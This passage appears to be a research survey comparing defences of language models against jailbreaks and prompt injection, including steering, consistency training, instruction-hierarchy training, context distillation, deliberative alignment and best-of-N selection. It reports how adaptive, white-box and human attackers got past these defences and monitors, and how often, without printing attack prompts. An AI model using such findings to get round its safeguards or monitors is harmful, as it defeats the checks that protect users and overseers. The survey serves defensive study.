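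A prompt that warned Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information did much better in the Gemini tests. It was placed after the untrusted text, just before the model's answer. In the calendar scenario, the strongest type of adaptive attack succeeded 10.8% of the time with this warning and 100% without it. The same type of attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had its special training but no warning. On this one test, the warning protected the older model far better than fine-tuning protected the newer one. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning is probably too closely tailored to this simple setting and may fail in more complex ones. It would also get in the way when a user wants the agent to share private information with someone.

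### Steering and best-of-N under attack

None of the twelve defences was a decoding-time method, so their failures are weak evidence about steering or best-of-N. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt, a form of training and several steering methods on the same four models. Their own method trains small networks to classify the model's activations as safe or unsafe. If the networks flag an activation as unsafe while the model is writing, the decoder makes the smallest change that moves it back towards the safe region.

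Each cell in the table gives the average success of nine known attack methods, then the success of an adaptive attack on the defended model.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Circuit Breakers | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 70.0% | 12.9% / 66.0% | 9.9% / 56.0% | 0.0% / 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 74.0% | 20.3% / 74.0% | 30.2% / 66.0% | 0.8% / 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% / 72.0% | 3.2% / 2.0% | 6.7% / 68.0% | 1.3% / 1.6% |
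| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 62.0% | 9.1% / 40.0% | 23.9% / 49.3% | 0.7% / 24.8% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the known attacks on every model, but on Gemma the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time. That rate varied widely over five runs, so BarrierSteer isn't clearly better than Circuit Breakers on Gemma. On Ministral and Qwen2, BarrierSteer was much safer than either alternative. The prompt was just as safe as BarrierSteer on Llama 2, but it raised over-refusal on XSTest from 41.6% to 68.0%, compared with 43.4% for BarrierSteer.

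Stronger steering can stop more adaptive attacks, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen2, a higher setting lowered the attacks' success rate from 24.8% to 1.3% but raised over-refusal from 29.4% to 69.7%. Tran and colleagues prove that their correction pushes activations towards the learned safe region, but the proof doesn't cover harmful text whose activations the networks wrongly classify as safe, and an adaptive attacker can search for such text. The comparison includes only one safety-training method designed to resist attacks, so it doesn't show that steering beats training in general.

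*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses steering to defend against prompt injection. While the model reads text returned by a tool, the method subtracts a fixed direction, which is meant to represent treating text as an instruction, from the activations of every token in that text. An adaptive attacker had six rounds to improve each injection using feedback from the defended agent. Steering lowered the attacker's success rate from 67% to 18% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 73% to 19% on Qwen3-30B, and both agents kept about 94% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On GPT-OSS-20B, the prompt-only defences gave little protection, but a version of the model trained with SecAlign, a preference-based method, did about as well as the steered one.

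Training had a clear advantage against attacks that leave the agent's action legitimate but change a detail of it, such as an address. With 24 attempts at each of 18 cases, the attacker succeeded in all 18 both without a defence and with Spotlighting, in 13 with steering and in 1 with SecAlign. But SecAlign's training data contained the same families of wording as the attack, so this result is closer to a test on known attacks. This overlap may explain much of the contrast with the 96% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues reported for Meta SecAlign.

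Russinovich also gave a white-box attacker the exact steering direction, and 2 of 52 attacks succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same gradient-based attacks did no better than simple injections on the undefended model, succeeding in 22 of 52 cases while the injections succeeded in 26.

There is less evidence on best-of-N. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested it on two small models after deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The attack was PAIR, with up to eight rounds of rewriting. Training lowered PAIR's success rate from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding best-of-N lowered the rate to 66% on Llama and left it at 18% on Qwen. PAIR responds to the model's answers but was not designed to defeat best-of-N, so a more specialised attack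 might do better.

Some decoding-time methods reportedly lose almost no protection under adaptive attack. *SafeInt* (2025), which alters a model's internal activations, reports success rates of 0–6% on Vicuna for two attacks optimised against the defended model. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that attacks adapted to its defence were no stronger than ordinary ones, but its developers optimised those attacks on a stand-in because they couldn't compute gradients through the real system. In both cases, the defence's developers also built the attack. Nasr and colleagues point out that such experiments can't prove a defence robust. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the harder the attackers tried.

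### Training a model to treat disguised requests alike

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would if someone asked the same thing plainly. In May 2026, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two forms of it on five reasoning models. The output form trains the model to give the disguised request the same reasoning and answer that it originally gave to the plain one. The activation form instead minimises

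$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|\,h_{\theta}(x_{\text{disguised}})[\ell,t]-h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\,\big\|^2$$

Here h is the model's activation at layer ℓ and token t, θ are the weights being trained, and θ₀ are the fixed original weights. The sum covers only the last few tokens before the model begins to reason, usually about six, which are the same for both requests. If an activation had two numbers, (2, 1) for the plain request and (0.5, 3) for the disguised one, the squared difference would add 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 to the loss. A second term applies the same penalty to harmless requests, which discourages the model from changing its behaviour on them.

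Consistency training takes its target from the original model, so it can't teach the model a refusal it never had. If the original model would help with a plain harmful request, the training makes it more likely to help with disguised versions too. The method therefore extends earlier safety training to new wordings, and would do little for a base model.

Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs of requests and 100 harmless prompts for each model. They then tested each defended model by training a separate 7-billion-parameter language model to attack it. The attacker received the defended model's answers and a harm score, but had no access to its weights. It made about 1,800 attempts during training and then 40 at each request. A request counted as broken if any of those 40 succeeded. MMLU, in the last column, is a test of general knowledge.

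| Model | No defence | Output form | Activation form | MMLU score with activation form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |

In Shah and colleagues' tests, attack success fell from 100% to 0% against an attacker retrained on the defended model. That is far better than any result in the evaluation of twelve defences, but the model also lost about 3 to 8 points on MMLU. They did not measure how often it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, which is the most likely side effect of such a large drop in attack success.

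### How far the result reaches

The 0% applies to one kind of attacker with one budget. Even for that attacker, the margin of error allows a true rate of up to about 4%. Shah and colleagues did not test white-box attacks or have people try to break the models, although people had beaten the automated search in the contest. An attacker that almost never succeeds also gets little feedback to learn from, a problem Shi and colleagues suspected in some of their own tests. Fixed jailbreaks failed every time on Qwen3-8B too, but the model had trained on similar jailbreaks.

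Results on prompt injection were much weaker. Shah and colleagues retrained the models to resist it and gave a new attacker eight attempts at each example. The attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 37% on GPT-OSS-20B, from 96% to 59% on Qwen3-8B, and only from 100% to 96% on Gemma. Fixed attacks from the same benchmark had succeeded 2% of the time on the defended Gemma. The eight attempts explain little of that gap, because if each had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time.

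The injection attacker was a smaller model than the jailbreak attacker, but it made more than ten times as many attempts in training, about 19,200 against each model. The extra attempts might explain some of the difference between the two settings. Running the jailbreak attacker for as long would show whether the 0% and 1% rates depend on its having made fewer attempts. The injection tests covered only single answers, so they don't show how well the training would protect an agent with tools.

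### The objective and the coverage of training

The two forms of consistency training used the same pairs of requests, so the difference in their results shows the effect of the training objective. On Qwen3-8B, the attacker succeeded on 30% of requests against the output form and none against the activation form. Shah and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a particular chain of reasoning under the output form, but is determined before the reasoning starts under the activation form. They tested this by replacing each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that led towards a harmful answer. Models trained with the activation form still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models trained with the output form often complied.

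Protection also depends on which attacks the training data covers. Google's training data for Gemini 2.5 included attacks that misused the email tool, but none that misused the calendar tool. Training lowered the success rate of the strongest attack method from 99.8% to 53.6% with email, but only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar. The training protected much better against an attack method that produces random-looking text, whose success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% with email and from 98.6% to 0% with the calendar.

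Nasr and colleagues draw a stricter lesson from earlier research on image recognition, where robustness lasted only when training generated new attacks against the model as it learned. But consistency training used a fixed set of jailbreaks and still held up against a retrained attacker. Either the right training objective can make up for fixed data, or the attacker was too weak to expose the model's remaining vulnerabilities. An independent team with a larger budget could test which explanation is right.

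Some of this training's benefit may also be available without changing the weights. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the trained and original versions of Qwen3-8B, then added that direction to the original model as it generated answers. At a moderate strength, the original model refused 61% of fixed jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. At twice that strength, it refused all the jailbreaks and 21% of the harmless prompts. Like InferAligner, this method takes its direction from a model that has already had the training. The effect was less clear-cut on the other four models, and Shah and colleagues did not retrain their attacker against a model steered this way.

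## Do prompts and training work better together?

Most comparisons so far compare a prompt with training, but a deployed assistant usually has both. Developers can combine them by training the model to obey its prompt, so that any rules an operator writes have more effect. They can also train the model to behave as if a particular prompt were there, and then leave the prompt out.

If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, a model trained to obey its prompt needs a rule in the prompt to refuse, and the operator can change that rule at any time. Developers can instead train the model to act as if the rule were always there, but then changing what it refuses takes more training.

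### Training a model to obey its prompt

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction wins when several conflict. System instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds an application, then the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. The rule works by narrowing a set B of acceptable answers, which starts as the set of all possible answers. For each role i, in order of priority, C_i is the set of answers that satisfy its instructions:

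$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a school's system prompt tells a tutor never to give the final answer to a homework question. If a pupil asks for a hint in French, only hints in French satisfy both instructions. If the pupil asks for the final answer, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore the pupil's instruction.

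The rule gives the system prompt priority regardless of its content, so a model still needs other safety training to refuse a harmful one.

To teach the rule by reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues needed a reliable way to score answers, but language-model judges make mistakes about such conflicts. In one example, the system prompt told the model to label a message "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and an attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive" in lower case, but the judge still scored the attack as successful.

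Each training task therefore has its own Python program to check the answer. Typical tasks are to include a certain word in every answer, write only in a fixed data format, or never reveal a PIN. Some tasks combine up to six such rules. The tasks are deliberately easy, so if a model fails one, it is probably because it followed the wrong instruction, not because it couldn't do the task.

A model could still score well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever a message mentions a PIN. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. Without these added requests, the average score on their over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, while the safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%.

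A separate attacker model writes the conflicting messages during training. It drafts a message, gets feedback on whether the current version of GPT-5-Mini broke its instructions, and revises the message within a limited number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then trains on the final message. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it revises them against an improving model. Nasr and colleagues recommend this kind of training.

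### The same policy before and after training

In the safety test, Guo and colleagues put a written policy for each type of disallowed content in the system prompt. They used difficult conversations meant to represent real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model was safer than the untrained model in every category when both were given the same policy.

Overall, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% without reducing helpfulness, so the odds of a safe answer rose about tenfold. It is unclear from the paper whether the 6.6% was measured on the untrained model with or without the policy, so some of that rise may come from the prompt.

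The training tasks left out jailbreaks and other requests that a program can't grade, so they taught the model little about which requests are dangerous. That information came from the policy in the prompt. Guo and colleagues suggest that an unsafe request conflicts with the policy much as the attacker's messages conflicted with the rules in training. If so, the training should add little safety when the prompt contains no policy. Testing the trained model without a policy would check this.

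This approach leaves an operator heavily dependent on the prompt, much as GPT-5.2 depended on its safety wording in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and had them keep refining their attempts. For each model and type of task, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The monitor in the last row is a second copy of the trained model that checks whether each answer breaks any instructions.

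| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

Guo and colleagues report this as a rise in robustness from 63.8% to 88.2%. People made more attempts against the trained model and succeeded less often, which is stronger evidence than a fixed list of attacks would give. But they were attacking the types of task the model had trained on, such as protecting a PIN. The result shows that the model followed its instructions more reliably, but it is only indirect evidence about how the model handles harmful requests. The monitor's extra benefit is also uncertain. Attackers succeeded in 31 of 265 tasks without it and 19 of 268 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

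Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails to attack the finished model, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate began low but kept rising during training, though more slowly when the monitor was in place.

The training made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on science and mathematics tests barely changed.

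### Reminders that stop helping

Guo and colleagues tried common defences on GPT-5-Mini before and after training and found that not every added prompt worked better afterwards. One defence restated the instruction hierarchy in the system prompt, and another repeated the higher-priority instruction after the lower-priority one. A third was best-of-4, with the model itself picking the answer that best followed the hierarchy.

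Most of these defences made the untrained model more robust. On the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of ability, and some defences reduced both.

The likely reason is that a reminder to follow the hierarchy repeats what the training already taught. A safety policy contains rules that the training did not cover, so it can still help. After this kind of training, an operator should probably use the prompt for specific rules about the application rather than general reminders. However, the tests of added defences used fixed attacks. The monitor helped little in those tests but slowed the automated attacker, so other defences might also help more against an attacker who adapts.

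### Training a prompt into the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation, a direct way to make a model behave as if a prompt were there. Their prompt C contained fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it:

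$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy and X is text from a large general collection. Suppose that in the email example, the prompt raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.4 to 0.9. The copy, which has no prompt, starts at 0.4, so its loss at that token is 0.55. The loss reaches zero when the copy also gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9.

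Ordinary fine-tuning on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting with it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of numbers. A model whose prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes better at continuing such lists, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

The distilled copies did about as well as the prompted models on many but not all tests, and reduced toxic text by a similar amount. When contractors compared the two on helpfulness and honesty, they preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. The main benefit of distillation was therefore efficiency, since the prompt no longer took up computation or space in the context window in every conversation.

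Context distillation trains a model to imitate the prompted model, so there is no particular reason to expect the result to be safer than the prompted model. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, a similar prompt did not make models harder to attack, and distilling it more accurately would not fix that. Also, none of the fourteen conversations used for distillation showed the assistant resisting a harmful request.

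### Training on answers written with a policy in view

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that reason before answering. The developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. They put the relevant part of a written safety specification into the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that is also given the specification filters the results. The developers then remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that passed the filter.

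In the email example, the training text might include the user's question, reasoning that cites a rule against unauthorised access, and a refusal. The prompt doesn't include the rule, so the model has to learn to produce it. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the specification.

Filtering and reinforcement learning let deliberative alignment improve on the prompted model, whereas context distillation has no way to do so. Keeping the specification in the prompt also has practical drawbacks. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* points out that a complete set of policies makes the input long and slows every answer, and that the model may miss the relevant policy.

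OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused harmless requests less often. Those models differ from o1 in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show whether this training made o1 safer than putting the specification in its prompt would have. Askell and colleagues made that type of comparison, but with much older models and a prompt that contained no refusals.

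### A safety prompt used only in training

ESPG, which Latif and colleagues used on VibeThinker-3B, also removes the safety prompt after training. At each training step, it updates the model using the scores of 30 randomly altered versions of the model, rather than training it to copy answers.

The safety prompt makes the scores more informative. Suppose the model gives harmful help with some request 99.9% of the time. If thirty altered versions each answered it once, all thirty would fail 97% of the time, and their equal scores would not show how to improve the model. With a prompt that makes some of the answers safe, the scores differ, and training can use those differences.

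For harmless requests, the reward depends on how helpful the answer is. For harmful ones, three quarters of the reward depends on the safety of the final answer and one quarter on the safety of the visible reasoning. The update also includes an anchor, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values θ₀:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Here ĝ is the direction that the scores favour, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the anchor.

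ESPG lowered VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate without the safety prompt from 15.4% to 9.9%, a fall of between 3.5 and 7.6 percentage points given the margin of error. The rate fell from 22.6% to 15.3% on SORRY-Bench requests and from 8.3% to 4.6% on AILuminate requests. The overall drop brought the reasoning model back to roughly the level of Qwen2.5-3B, the model it descends from, which had a rate of 10.5%. With the anchor switched off, the rate was 13.8%, not clearly different from the original 15.4%.

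The evidence comes from one model and one training run for each version of the method. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers during training and also judged the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that Claude rates highly. Latif and colleagues also checked earlier trial runs on the same test requests. The test didn't measure how much the safety prompt would still add if an operator kept it after training.

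### A safety prompt used only afterwards

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, recommend the opposite arrangement, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". A developer fine-tunes a model without a safety prompt and adds the prompt only when the model is in use. Here the fine-tuning teaches a new task, and the aim is to preserve the model's existing safety.

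In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on school math problems from GSM8K. They gave it 400 direct harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score on a five-point harm scale. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three training runs.

| Safety prompt in mathematics training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
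|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No such training | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt both during fine-tuning and afterwards produced harmful answers most often. Lyu and colleagues found that safety fell most when the inputs had the same format as the fine-tuning data. The mathematics examples contained no refusals, so training with the safety prompt probably taught the model to comply whenever that prompt was present. Self-Reminder had the same problem. Harmful answers reached 21.5% when Lyu and colleagues used it both in training and afterwards, compared with 0.2% when they used it only afterwards.

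Adding the safety prompt only during use, not during the mathematics training, lowered mathematics accuracy by about three points, and it gave less protection against a stronger attack. Attack prompts optimised with the GCG method succeeded 36.7% of the time with no safety prompt in training or use, and 15.0% of the time with the safety prompt only during use. Before the mathematics training, they had succeeded 2.0% of the time against the model with the safety prompt.

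Developers can also mix refusals of harmful requests into the fine-tuning data. This reduced harmful answers almost to zero when the test requests resembled the added examples. It worked less well on 100 requests that combined mathematics problems with harmful tasks. The original model resisted nearly all of these, but after fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was high even with the added refusals. Leaving the safety prompt out during training and using it only afterwards reduced that rate significantly.

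The results of ESPG and "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" are compatible, although the two use the prompt at opposite stages. ESPG rewards safe answers while the prompt is present, so training strengthens the behaviour that the prompt specifies. The mathematics training in "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" reinforced only answers to mathematics problems, and could weaken the prompt's effect if the prompt was present. An operator teaching a model a new task therefore has good reason to leave the safety prompt out of the training data and restore it afterwards. This evidence comes from chat models of 2023 and early 2024, so it would be worth repeating the tests on a current reasoning model.

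### Choosing among a trained model's answers

Developers can also combine training with a decoding method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, from April 2026, adds best-of-8 to small models trained with deliberative alignment. The researchers trained six "student" models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning and refusals written by seven other models.

The students still gave many unsafe answers after training. But when the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. Some of the remaining unsafe behaviour was therefore due to chance, so best-of-N could help reduce it.

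Instead of a reward model, the researchers used the student's original version to choose among the answers. At the last token of each answer, they compared the activations of the trained student, h_new, with those of the original, h_old:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if both point in exactly the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity than safe ones, so the decoder returns the answer with the lowest similarity. The researchers conclude that the unsafe answers came from behaviour of the original model that survived the training. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

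The table shows the average relative change in attack success rate compared with taking a single answer. For example, a change of −30% would lower a rate of 20% to 14%.

| Training stage and way of choosing | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training, lowest similarity | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, lowest similarity | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% |
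| After supervised training, most confident answer | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |

Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident made the results much worse, so extra samples are useful only with a suitable scorer. Choosing by similarity also reduced usefulness. In relative terms, scores fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on part of MMLU after supervised training, and by 5.3% and 9.7% after reinforcement learning. An operator would also have to generate eight answers per request and keep the original model available to score them.

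The benefit seems specific to models trained this way. On ordinary instruction-tuned models, the same selection method changed attack success by less than 3%. As with ESPG, one judge had several roles. Llama-3-Guard-8B filtered the training data, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning and measured attack success, so the measured gains might be smaller with a different judge.

How much room was left for improvement depended heavily on the quality of the training data. Some teacher models produced much safer students than others, and larger teachers weren't always better. A weak teacher could also make a stronger student much less useful. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half of its measured usefulness when trained on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

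Against the PAIR attack, the same selection gave almost no improvement over training alone, perhaps because none of the eight answers was safe when the attack successfully rewrote the prompt.
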